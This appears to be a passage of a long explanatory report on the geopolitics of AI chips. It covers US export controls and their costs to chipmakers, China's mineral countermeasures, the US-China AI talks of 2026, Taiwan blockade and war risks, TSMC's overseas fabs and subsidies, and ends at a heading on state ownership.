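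Chan expects Chinese models to fall further behind American ones in the near term. But he thinks the move to Chinese chips could make the country's developers less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time, and that the real test will be models trained entirely on those chips. If such models stay within about six months of American ones without rented Nvidia chips or large-scale distillation, it will be much harder to argue that the controls are slowing Chinese AI.

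## What do the controls cost, and how have other countries responded?

Export controls have cost chip companies billions of dollars in Chinese sales, but Nvidia, the best-known case, has grown so fast elsewhere that the loss is barely visible in its revenue. Its quarterly revenue doubled in the year to October 2026 while it sold little to China. China has responded with its own export controls on metals and rare earths, and has discouraged its companies from buying some of the American chips they can legally import. Countries that trade with both sides have mostly adapted to the American rules, though several have complained.

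### What companies have lost

Nvidia's most visible loss came in April 2025, when BIS suddenly began requiring a licence for the H20. The company wrote off $4.5 billion, missed about $2.5 billion of sales that quarter and warned of another $8 billion in missed sales the next. AMD wrote off about $800 million on a similar chip, the MI308. By December AMD had licences for some MI308s and was prepared to pay the American government a 15 per cent charge on them, according to Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025).

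According to The Standard, Nvidia described its data-centre sales to China as near zero in August 2026, but they reached $2.4 billion in the three months to October. *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) identifies the products as licensed Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H200 and H20. If they were all H200s at roughly $30,000 each, Nvidia sold about 80,000, or 9 per cent of the number BIS had approved by May. Colette Kress, who was running the company during Jensen Huang's brief absence, gave no reason for ending these shipments in November.

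Nvidia used to earn at least 20 per cent of its data-centre revenue from China and a few other restricted markets. At that share, it would have earned about $26 billion there in the quarter to October. It lost much less than that because chips were in short supply and it could sell them to other customers. Each lost Chinese sale therefore cost it little more than the difference between what the Chinese buyer and the next customer would pay. The loss is much larger when demand is weak, or when Nvidia has already made the chips for China, as in April 2025.

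ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026, according to Eastland. Based on the company's 2025 sales of €32.7 billion, that would be about €6.5 billion. China's share of its equipment sales was twice as high in 2024. The controls don't explain the whole decline, because Chinese factories had been stockpiling machines and customers elsewhere have since ordered more.

The broadest study of these costs, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York published in 2024, covers earlier controls. Matteo Crosignani and colleagues examined American suppliers whose Chinese customers had come under export controls. In the weeks around an announcement, the suppliers' shares fell about 2.5 per cent relative to what overall market movements would imply, a loss in market value of $857 million for the average company and $130 billion in total. Revenue, profits and employment also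 fell. Many suppliers dropped Chinese customers that the controls did not cover, and the researchers found no evidence that the suppliers replaced lost customers with new ones at home or in allied countries.

Most of that evidence predates the AI boom, which has added trillions of dollars to Nvidia's market value. The boom did not help suppliers of ordinary components that lost their main Chinese customers, so the study is still a better guide to those companies than Nvidia's accounts are.

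### Do lost sales starve research?

Opponents of the controls argue that revenue from China pays for American research. In 2020 the Boston Consulting Group forecast that a complete ban on sales to Chinese customers would cost American chip companies 37 per cent of their revenue and force deep cuts in research.

Nvidia has not had to make such cuts. NVIDIA (2025) reported operating expenses of $5.8 billion for the quarter to October 2025, up from $4.3 billion a year earlier, although it was selling almost no H20s. About four fifths of these expenses were for research and development. In the first nine months of that financial year, the company returned $37 billion to shareholders, more than twice its operating expenses, so a lack of money did not limit its research. A year later, its quarterly profit of $65.3 billion exceeded its entire revenue for the same quarter of 2025.

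The consultants described a complete ban, which never came, and few people in 2020 foresaw the demand for AI chips. The argument is more plausible for toolmakers. ASML spends about €4.7 billion a year on research. If it lost €6.5 billion of Chinese sales at its usual gross margin of around 52 per cent, its gross profit would fall by about €3.4 billion. ASML made a net profit of €9.6 billion in 2025, so it could absorb that now, but the same fall during a downturn would put more pressure on its research budget.

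### China's own export controls

China dominates the supply of several materials that chipmakers and weapons manufacturers need. It produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, about 80 per cent of its natural graphite and 36 per cent of its mined antimony, according to American government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The two governments have tightened and relaxed their controls in rough sequence:

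| Date | American or allied measure | Chinese measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-2023 | Japanese and Dutch controls on chipmaking equipment | Licences for gallium and germanium exports |
| December 2024 | Controls on HBM and more equipment | Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025 | Worldwide tariffs | Licences for seven rare earths |
| September and October 2025 | Entity List extended to affiliates | Wider rare earth controls |
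| November 2025 | Affiliate rule suspended | Wider rare earth controls and mineral ban suspended |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | Threat of countermeasures, but mineral ban still suspended |

Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025) reports that China's 2024 ban caused shortages in the United States and that some companies got supplies through third countries. Chinese buyers of Nvidia chips had used the same method. The overall damage was probably modest, since the US Geological Survey had estimated that a complete ban on gallium and germanium would reduce American GDP by about $3.4 billion.

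Rare earths gave China more leverage because manufacturers use them in the strong magnets in car motors and missiles, and China refines about 90% of the world's supply. China restricted rare earth exports in April 2025 in response to tariffs, not chip rules, and within weeks some car factories stopped work for lack of magnets. That July, as shipments resumed, the United States withdrew new restrictions on selling chip-design software to China.

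The next dispute began on 29 September 2025, when BIS extended the Entity List to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies. The change could have affected tens of thousands of companies, according to *Beijing's anger at 'extremely malicious' US move to ramp up pressure* (Liu, 2025). Ten days later China announced controls on goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value, compared with 25 per cent in the usual American rule. China also planned case-by-case reviews of rare earth exports for chips at 14 nm and below. Under these rules, a German company might have needed Chinese permission to sell a magnet to a factory in Texas, much as TSMC needs American permission to ship an AI chip to Shenzhen.

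Trump and Xi Jinping settled the dispute in South Korea on 30 October. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, confirmed that the United States had suspended its affiliate rule in exchange for China's pause, according to The Telegraph India's *Trump and Xi announce pause on rare earth controls*. China kept its April licence requirements and still bars exports of controlled materials to the American military.

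China's hold on gallium should be easier to break than ASML's on EUV machines. Gallium is a by-product of refining bauxite into alumina, and other countries produced more of it before cheap Chinese supplies undercut them. But new plants take time, and a factory that runs out of an essential material stops at once. In November 2025, Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025) expected no Western project to reach scale within a year.

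### Why China has held back since November

The American rule of November 2026 threatened a large part of China's computing supply. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented foreign data centres and another 7 per cent from smuggling, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). On 17 November, the day after BIS released the rule, China's Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted.

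China could have retaliated simply by letting its suspension of the mineral ban expire on 27 November. Instead, it extended the suspension until 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, told Bloomberg that China was being patient while the United States decided what it wanted, and that the response would depend on the harm to Chinese companies. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* adds that Xi wants stable relations before a Communist Party congress in 2027.

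The two-month extension lets China see how strictly BIS enforces the rule before deciding. It also preserves what The Business Times calls a tacit bargain, in which China keeps exporting minerals and the United States imposes no new technology restrictions. Both governments have complaints about the bargain. Before the November rule, American officials had been protesting that rare earth magnets were arriving too slowly.

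### Why China discourages legal purchases

In August 2025, soon after the United States agreed to license the H20 again, Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work. They cited security concerns, including the alleged back doors. In September the internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip designed for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. Reuters reported in November that new data centres with state funding could use only Chinese AI chips. In January 2026 it reported that customs officials had instructions to keep out the H200.

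Bessent said in November 2026 that there had been a "paucity of orders" for the H200 because China was building its own chip industry (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That describes what the Chinese government wants better than what Chinese companies want. Tencent and Alibaba had American approval for 225,000 chips between them, and unidentified buyers spent $2.4 billion on Hopper chips in a single quarter.

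The policy secures orders for Huawei but hurts China's AI developers. It also weakens the argument, which Trump repeated on 20 November, that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves" (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). China was discouraging purchases of American chips even when the United States was willing to sell them.

### The Gulf, South-East Asia and Europe

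The Gulf states have used investment and security promises to obtain chips. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. This is one of the clearest cases of the controls giving Washington influence over another country's choice of technology. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. That November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions.

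However, the American position remains unpredictable. According to KJZZ, Trump said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States. That is hard to reconcile with the Gulf agreements.

Malaysia tried to address American concerns with its own export controls. Since July 2025, anyone exporting or transhipping American high-performance AI chips through the country has needed a permit and had to notify the government at least 30 days in advance. The measure applies only to chips that leave Malaysia, so it does not stop Chinese companies from renting chips that stay there. In Singapore, prosecutors charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over about $390 million of servers. Both countries still came under the licence requirement of November 2026. Local cloud companies are now at a disadvantage because they need licences for chips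 that nearby American-owned competitors can import under an exemption.

Thailand faces the same requirement, but it still signed a trade document with Trump in Manila that week. It evidently valued access to the American market enough to keep negotiating.

The loudest European complaints about chip licences were about the AI Diffusion Rule, which gave ten EU members largely free access to AI chips and put limits on the other 17. The European Commission objected that the United States should treat the EU as a secure partner, not a threat. Israel was also outside the favoured group, and its chip designers face trouble under the November rule as well.

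The dispute over the affiliate rule also hurt European companies. The rule was aimed at Chinese technology companies, but it also covered Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips owned by the listed Chinese company Wingtech. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, citing concerns about its management. The government said it acted on its own judgement. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers soon ran short of parts that cost a few cents each.

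Buyers who resent American licences have few Chinese alternatives so far. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project using Huawei's Ascend chips, but withdrew the statement a day later. Huawei has offered small numbers of Ascend chips to customers in the Middle East and South-East Asia, but it can't meet demand at home. BIS has warned that using Ascend chips anywhere may violate American law. Investors expect demand for Chinese chips to grow. The day after BIS released the November rule, SMIC's shares rose by as much as 9 per cent, while those of the AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell.

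### Do the controls feed an arms race?

Some critics think the controls make dangerous AI more likely. They argue that Chinese leaders see the controls as proof that the United States will use any lead to hold China back, so they race harder and disclose less. In the critics' view, Chinese leaders also have less reason to accept limits on AI, since a limit could lock in the American advantage. China Daily made a version of this argument in an editorial on 12 November, accusing the United States of urging cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports. The newspaper speaks for a government that wants the controls lifted, but the distrust it describes may still be sincere.

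Defenders reply that a larger lead gives American developers time to make their systems safe, and that the United States can offer access to chips in negotiations.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, contains a model that helps to compare these effects. Teams race to build a powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking less care. Let Δ be the leader's advantage over the next team, measured against the speed a team gains by taking no care at all. Let *e* be the enmity between them, which is 1 if a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster and close to 0 if it hardly minds. If the teams know each other's abilities, the leader's level of care, which is also the probability that its AI is safe, is

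s = Δ ÷ e

up to a maximum of 1. If the leader took more care than this, its rival would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lead is 0.3 and the enmity is 0.6. The probability of a safe outcome is then 0.5. If export controls increase the lead to 0.45, the probability rises to 0.75. But if they also increase the enmity to 0.9, it falls back to 0.5. So the controls reduce the danger only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase the enmity.

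The model assumes that the leader wants to use its advantage to be careful. Trump's comments at his September summit with Xi suggest otherwise. He claimed a lead of at least a year and said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If American developers use the extra months only to move further ahead, the controls have not provided time for safety.

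The bargaining argument also has a weak record so far. In 2025 the United States traded away an export control for rare earths, which undid China's retaliation but won no commitments on AI. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump told Fox News in November that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Sales would then depend on the age of the chip rather than on anything China does. The AI Overwatch Act would leave a president even less to bargain with, which was David Sacks's objection to it.

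### The AI talks of autumn 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and in September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue within their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The two governments then agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. In November Bessent said they would also share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

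BIS released the November rule three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, which provided a rough test of whether new controls would wreck these talks. The meeting went ahead, and China promised more cooperation on AI in its summary. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The two governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網.

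CNA found no mention of chips in Trump's opening remarks or in the Chinese summary of the meeting. Chips may have come up in private, since Bessent said afterwards that Trump had taken a "very firm line" on which chips China could buy. But the two governments announced nothing that linked access to chips with limits on AI.

The result counts against the claim that China will refuse to discuss AI safety while the controls remain. It is weaker evidence about trust, because the two sides agreed to very little. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included the promise on military decisions. An incident channel is also useful to governments that distrust each other, and neither side has to give anything up for it. A limit on training large models would require both to give up far more, and China would have to believe that the United States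 was not simply protecting its lead.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in mid-December, and by then Congress may be voting on the defence bill, which includes new chip controls. The trade truce expires on 10 January, and China's suspension of its mineral ban ends on 27 January.

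## What if Taiwan's output stopped, and can production be moved?

A war or full blockade would cut off most of the world's supply of new AI chips within weeks, and replacing Taiwan's factories would take years. TSMC is building plants abroad, mainly in Arizona, but on current plans about 70 per cent of its capacity at 2 nm and below would still be in Taiwan in 2030.

Chips already in data centres would keep working, since very few fail each year. AI companies would therefore keep their existing computing power for at least the first few years, but would add less to it.

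### Earthquakes, fuel shortages, blockade and invasion

Earthquakes are the most common threat and the one TSMC handles best. In April 2024 Taiwan had its strongest earthquake in 25 years. TSMC had more than 70 per cent of its machines running again within ten hours and didn't change its revenue forecast for the year. A direct hit on one site would be worse. A leading-edge wafer spends about three months in the factory, so a site that lost every wafer in progress would lose about three months of output even if its machines survived. TSMC could move some of the work to its other Taiwanese sites, but it makes 2 nm chips only in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung.

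A fuel shortage would affect all the sites at once. Taiwan imports more than 95 per cent of its energy. It closed its last nuclear reactor in May 2025 and now generates about half of its electricity from gas, but it stores only enough gas for about 11 days. Coal stocks last more than a month. TSMC uses roughly a tenth of the country's electricity, so the government could keep the factories going for some weeks by cutting off other users. But TSMC's suppliers need power too, and even a short interruption can spoil wafers. Chip output would probably fall over several weeks and recover a few months after the fuel returned, and no other company could fill the gap in that time.

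TSMC also has doubts about Taiwan's power supply in peacetime. In January 2026 its chairman, C.C. Wei, questioned whether supply would keep up with the company's expansion. The economy ministry replied that there was no need to worry but gave no figures, according to The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027*.

China could also cause a fuel shortage deliberately. In a *quarantine*, its coast guard would stop and inspect some of the ships bound for Taiwan and call this law enforcement. Finished chips are light and valuable enough to leave by air, so AI chip exports could continue as long as China let fuel and chemicals through. In a *blockade*, the Chinese armed forces would stop nearly all traffic by sea and air. Exports could end on the first day, and the factories would slow down as fuel ran out. The Center for Strategic and International Studies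 ran 26 war games of a blockade for a 2025 report and found that energy was Taiwan's weakest point. Natural gas would last about ten days if no ships got through.

An invasion would stop production at once, and China would be unlikely to capture TSMC's factories in working order. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the factories inoperable because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers of materials, parts and software. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could also remotely disable the factories' extreme ultraviolet lithography machines.

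In 2021 the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that replacing Taiwan's foundries would take at least three years and $350 billion. That estimate now looks optimistic, since Wei says a new process takes five to seven years to develop and bring to high volume. Samsung and Intel could start sooner in their existing factories, but designers would first have to adapt their chips to a different process.

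### What a war would cost

Estimates of the economic damage range from $490 billion to more than $10 trillion, mostly because they measure different events:

| Source | Event | Cost | What the figure counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boston Consulting Group and Semiconductor Industry Association, 2021 | Taiwan's foundries stop for a year | $490 billion | Lost revenue of electronics makers |
| Rhodium Group, 2022 | Blockade | More than $2 trillion | Economic activity at risk, before sanctions or a wider crisis |
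| Institute for Economics and Peace, 2023 | Blockade | $2.7 trillion | World output lost in the first year |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | Blockade | About $5 trillion | World output lost in the first year |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | War involving the United States | About $10 trillion | World output lost in the first year |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 update | War involving the United States | About $10.6 trillion | World output lost in the first year |

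The $10 trillion was about a tenth of world output. Bloomberg's economists assumed that the world would lose Taiwan's chips, trade between China and the American side would collapse, and financial markets would fall sharply. In their 2024 scenario, output fell by 40 per cent in Taiwan, 16.7 per cent in China and 6.7 per cent in the United States. The total does not measure the value of TSMC, because much of the loss would happen even if every chip factory survived.

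Rhodium's figure comes closer to isolating the effect of losing the chips. Rhodium estimates that companies that could not make their products without them would lose up to $1.6 trillion in revenue. This overstates the loss of output, because a carmaker's revenue, for example, includes what it pays for steel and tyres.

Most of these estimates also predate the AI boom. High-performance computing made up 41 per cent of TSMC's revenue in 2022 and 68 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. A stoppage now would harm AI companies and their investors relatively more, and phone makers relatively less.

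### The silicon shield

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term *silicon shield* in a 2001 book, which argued that Taiwan's chip industry protects it from attack. In one version of the argument, China won't attack because it would lose chips it needs. In the other, China is deterred because it knows the United States would defend Taiwan to protect its own supply.

We can't learn much about either version from history. China has not invaded Taiwan since TSMC was founded in 1987, but it didn't invade in the four decades before that either. Critics add that Beijing's claim to Taiwan is about sovereignty, and that governments often accept large economic losses in a war. Russia, for example, invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though Europe was its main gas customer.

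The shield could still give an undecided Chinese leader one more reason to delay an attack, particularly if he thought Chinese factories would be able to replace TSMC in ten years. That reason would grow weaker each year.

Export controls may weaken the shield further. The technology analyst Ben Thompson has argued that if Chinese companies can't use TSMC, China loses less by destroying it. He would let them buy from TSMC but restrict chipmaking equipment, which would keep China dependent on Taiwan. TSMC's accounts give his argument some support, because customers based in China provided about a fifth of its revenue in 2019 and under a tenth in 2025. The rule of November 2026 will probably reduce that share further.

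The main counterargument is that China would still lose a great deal. TSMC classifies its revenue by where customers are headquartered, so a Qualcomm processor counts as American even if it goes into a Xiaomi phone. Chinese factories also use Taiwanese chips to assemble much of the world's electronics. In Bloomberg's 2024 scenario, most of the damage to China would presumably come from lost trade, which export controls on AI chips hardly affect.

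Thompson's argument is harder to answer if China cares about its position relative to the United States. Without TSMC, American companies would get few new AI chips, while Huawei could still get chips from SMIC. But China would not catch up quickly. By the earlier estimates, China had the equivalent of about 1.9 million H100s at the end of 2025. If the United States had seven times as many, it was ahead by about 11 million. Huawei's target for 2026 is equivalent to 375,000 H100s. If the United States got no new chips, China would need about five years to close the gap if Huawei doubled its output every year, or 30 years if output stayed at the 2026 target.

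Some critics compare the controls to the American oil embargo of 1941, which helped persuade Japan to go to war. But Japan could hope to capture and use oil fields in South-East Asia, whereas China has little hope of capturing TSMC in working order, so seizing it would not solve a chip shortage. The comparison is more worrying if Chinese leaders believe they could capture TSMC intact.

On balance, the controls probably weaken Taiwan's "silicon shield", but only slightly, because advanced AI chips are a small part of what China would lose in a war. This drawback is too small to decide whether the controls are worthwhile.

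### What TSMC is building abroad

TSMC's planned US investment has grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion, and it now covers 12 chip factories and packaging plants. When TSMC broke ground on the fifth factory in Phoenix on 4 December 2026, President Trump said the total had reached $365 billion. *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026) also reported a new commitment. A TSMC spokesperson later said the total was still $265 billion, according to *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab* (Focal News, 2026). Wei had probably been referring to the $100 billion he announced in July. TSMC's formal statements give the same $265 billion total, according to *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (EconoTimes, 2026).

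Even the smaller figure is only a plan. TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* reports that TSMC has given no construction timetable for the July expansion and will build as demand requires.

Arizona currently makes 4 nm chips, a generation behind Taiwan's 3 nm and two behind its 2 nm:

| Process | Volume production in Taiwan | Volume production abroad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 nm | 2022 | Arizona, late 2024 |
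| 3 nm | Late 2022 | Arizona, third quarter of 2027; Japan, 2028 |
| 2 nm | Late 2025 | Arizona, between 2028 and 2030 |
| 1.4 nm | 2028 | Arizona's fifth factory, no date |

The 2028 date for 2 nm production in Arizona is an estimate. TSMC will start installing machines in its third Arizona factory in September 2027 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). The second factory needs about a year to go from installing machines to volume production, so the third could reach volume production in the second half of 2028. TSMC's original target was the end of the decade.

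TSMC has also made its plans in Japan more ambitious. Its first factory in Kumamoto makes chips at 12 to 28 nm, mostly for cars and industrial equipment. TSMC planned to make 6 to 12 nm chips at the second, but will now make 15,000 wafers of 3 nm chips a month there, according to *Taiwan government approves TSMC's 3nm upgrade for second Japan fab* (Tseng and Shih, 2026). The plant in Dresden, which TSMC is building with three European chip companies, will make car and industrial chips at 12 nm and above, so it won't add to the supply of AI chips.

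TSMC's plans in Texas are less certain. It has applied for local tax breaks for a $22.6 billion factory in Brazos County, which would make chips at 2 nm or below from 2031 (Downing, 2026, *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*). The site is one county away from Elon Musk's proposed Terafab. Musk has said TSMC could sublease part of his site but not run the factory, and Wei will take part only if TSMC runs it. Morningstar analysts left Texas out of their forecasts because nobody had agreed to anything, according to Asianet Newsable.

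TSMC's factories outside Taiwan could have about 20 per cent of its total capacity by 2028, and its US factories could have about 30 per cent of its capacity at 2 nm and below by 2030. These figures come from the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, as cited in Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026).

### Wafers from Arizona, packages from Taiwan

TSMC's Arizona campus could already make more AI chips than its small size suggests. Tim Cook, Apple's former chief executive, said it would produce more than 100 million chips for Apple in 2026. If each chip is about the size of a phone processor, a wafer yields around 560 good ones, so Apple's order would take about 15,000 wafers a month.

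Suppose that in an emergency TSMC used those wafers for Nvidia's B200, which needs two large dies. At 29 good dies per wafer, as in the earlier yield example, the factory could supply

15,000 × 29 ÷ 2 × 12 ≈ 2.6 million B200s a year

That equals about 6 million H100s, or roughly two thirds of Nvidia's 2026 production. The change would take months, and Apple would lose its chips. Still, the calculation suggests that wafers need not be the bottleneck for long, because even a very large number of AI chips uses only a small part of TSMC's capacity.

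Packaging is the bigger problem. TSMC has announced two advanced packaging plants in Arizona but doesn't yet run one there, so finished AI wafers from Phoenix generally have to go to Taiwan for packaging. In a blockade they would be useless until another company could package them. The American packaging company Amkor is building a plant near Phoenix but doesn't expect to start production until 2028. Intel's packaging lines and Amkor's existing factories in South Korea could take some of the work after months of testing.

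The chips also depend on Taiwan in less obvious ways. SK Hynix has TSMC make the base dies for its newest high-bandwidth memory. *TSMC's $265B Arizona Bet Reshapes Global AI Hardware Race* (Hart, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin system uses 150 supply-chain partners in Taiwan. Nvidia can't ship the system if one essential part is missing, so moving the wafer factories alone would not protect American supply.

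### How much more an American chip costs

TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, said in 2022 that making chips in the United States cost about 50 per cent more than in Taiwan. Later estimates are lower. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in 2025 that her company's Arizona-made chips would cost between 5 and 20 per cent more. The research firm TechInsights estimated that processing a wafer costs less than 10 per cent more in the United States, because the machines cost the same everywhere and labour is a small part of the total.

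The cost difference hardly matters for AI chips. If a wafer costs $20,000 and yields 29 large dies, each die costs about $690. A 20 per cent increase would add less than $140 to a chip that sells for roughly $30,000. The same percentage increase on a cheap car chip could lose the chipmaker the order. The small effect on AI chips helps explain why American customers have pressed TSMC to build faster in Arizona, and why the company expects only a moderate fall in its margins.

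### Subsidies, tariffs and the trade agreement

The United States has paid TSMC to build in Arizona and threatened tariffs on chips made elsewhere. Under the CHIPS Act of 2022, the Biden administration awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans. The tax credit for chip factories is worth more, and in 2025 Congress raised it from 25 to 35 per cent of the investment for projects that begin construction before the end of 2026. If TSMC's whole plan qualified, the credit would come to about $93 billion, but much of the plan won't qualify unless Congress extends the deadline. The deadline may be one reason TSMC started work on the fifth factory in December.

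Whether this is good value depends on the risk of war. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of war is 1 per cent each year and that a war would cause $10 trillion of damage, a third of it due to missing chips. If American factories prevented a third of the damage from missing chips, they would save the world about $11 billion a year on average, which would cover a $93 billion credit in about eight years. At a risk of 0.1 per cent, it would take more than 80 years. The calculation also counts the benefit of chips that the factories can't yet package.

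The trade agreement of January 2026 uses tariffs for the same purpose. Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government promised to guarantee another $250 billion of credit. In return, the United States cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 per cent and exempted some chip imports from its national-security tariff. A chipmaker building an American factory may import up to 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity without paying that tariff, and up to 1.5 times that capacity once the factory is finished.

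For example, if TSMC were building a factory for 20,000 wafers a month, it could import chips from 50,000 wafers a month duty-free during construction and from 30,000 afterwards. A company that wants to keep the larger allowance therefore has to start another factory. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs behind the general rate, but the chip allowance is based on a different law.

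It isn't clear how much these measures changed TSMC's plans. Wei attributes the expansion to demand from American customers, who provide most of TSMC's revenue. In January he avoided a question about whether TSMC had promised more factories in exchange for lower tariffs, and in July he added $100 billion to the expansion. Demand and pressure were both strong in that period, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed.

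The Trump administration wants more US production than TSMC has planned. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick aims to have 40 per cent of leading-edge manufacturing in the United States before Trump's term ends in January 2029. "You can't have all semiconductor manufacturing 80 miles from China," he said, as quoted in Evertiq's *Taiwan pushes back on US calls to relocate semiconductor capacity* (2026). Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, replied that moving 40 per cent of the island's capacity was "impossible".

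The two were talking about different things. The American share can rise without any factory leaving Taiwan, because new factories in Arizona count towards it, as do Intel's and Samsung's American plants. But TSMC's share of 30 per cent for 2030 is 10 points below the target and a year after the deadline, so Intel and Samsung would have to grow quickly to make up the difference.

### Taiwan's two-generation rule

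Taiwan limits the technology TSMC can use abroad. In late 2025 officials said the company's overseas factories must use processes at least two generations behind its best one in Taiwan, rather than one generation as before. The government applies this rule, known as N-2, when it reviews large investments abroad, which it can refuse on security grounds.

So far, Taiwan's government has approved TSMC's main plans. It cleared 3 nm production in Japan in March 2026. In July it let TSMC put another $20 billion into its Arizona subsidiary, according to *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion Arizona expansion* (Han, 2026).

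The effect of the rule depends on what counts as a generation. TSMC planned to begin 1.6 nm production in Taiwan in the second half of 2026, using a process closely related to 2 nm. If officials count 1.6 nm as a new generation, 3 nm will be two generations behind when Arizona starts making it in 2027. If they count 1.6 nm as a version of 2 nm, 3 nm will be only one generation behind, and making it in Arizona will break the rule. The same question arises for 2 nm in Arizona in 2028, when Taiwan should have reached 1.4 nm.

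The fifth Arizona factory is harder to reconcile with the rule. It is supposed to make 1.4 nm chips, so Taiwan would first have to move two generations beyond 1.4 nm, probably after 2030. The 1.3 nm process due in 2029 reuses 1.4 nm designs, so it would be a weak candidate for a new generation. Taiwan will have to delay the factory, interpret the rule generously or change it.

For now the rule mostly requires what TSMC would do anyway. The company starts each process near its research engineers in Hsinchu, who fix the early faults, and copies it abroad once it works. The rule would matter much more if Washington demanded the newest process as soon as Taiwan had it, because Taipei would have a legal reason to refuse. The rule also preserves the second version of the silicon shield, since the United States would still need Taiwan for the newest chips.

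### Closer to Washington, still one company

Factories in Arizona give the American government more direct control over AI chips. A chip made in Phoenix is subject to American export law from the start, so officials don't need to rely on the foreign direct product rule or TSMC's dependence on American machines. They can inspect the factory, demand its records and bring a case in an American court. In an emergency, they could also use the Defense Production Act to make the plant fill some customers' orders first, which they can't do with a factory in Hsinchu.

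For other countries this is a mixed benefit. A cloud company in Germany would be less exposed to a blockade of Taiwan but more exposed to US government decisions. The Japanese factory is a partial exception because Japan could direct its output, although US export law would still cover its AI chips.

Moving production to TSMC's Arizona factories does not make buyers less dependent on the company itself. In August 2018 a computer virus spread through its factories in Hsinchu, Taichung and Tainan and stopped production for up to three days. A similar failure could reach Arizona if the factories there shared the same systems. In an ordinary shortage, TSMC would also still set prices and decide which customers to serve first, wherever it made the wafers.

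The foreign plants would also struggle if Taiwan were cut off for long. TSMC has 3,500 employees in Arizona, according to WPXI's *Trump heads to Arizona to highlight jobs tied to AI boom*, out of more than 80,000 worldwide. TSMC does most of its process research in Taiwan. The Arizona plants could probably keep making chips with their existing processes as long as they had parts and materials. Developing the next process would be much harder without the engineers in Hsinchu, and the research centre TSMC plans in Arizona would need years to replace them.

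## Would state ownership govern access better?

State ownership gives a government more say than export controls do over what a chip company makes, but little say over who uses the chips abroad. A shareholder has no rights over a chip once the company sells it, while export law still applies to the buyer and anyone the buyer resells to. Ownership works best for data centres, because the operator can choose the users and see what they run.

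A government can own chip companies, or the chips themselves, in several ways:

| Form | What the government gets | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minority stake | Some of the votes and profits, sometimes a board seat | American shares in Intel, Taiwanese shares in TSMC |
| Golden share | A veto over certain decisions, without a majority | U.S. Steel, since 2025 |
| Full nationalisation | Every decision | A British military chip factory, bought in 2024 |
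| Public computing centre | The chips, and the choice of users | Isambard-AI in Bristol |
| Joint international ownership | A share of the chips' time | The European Union's shared supercomputers |

### The American stake in Intel

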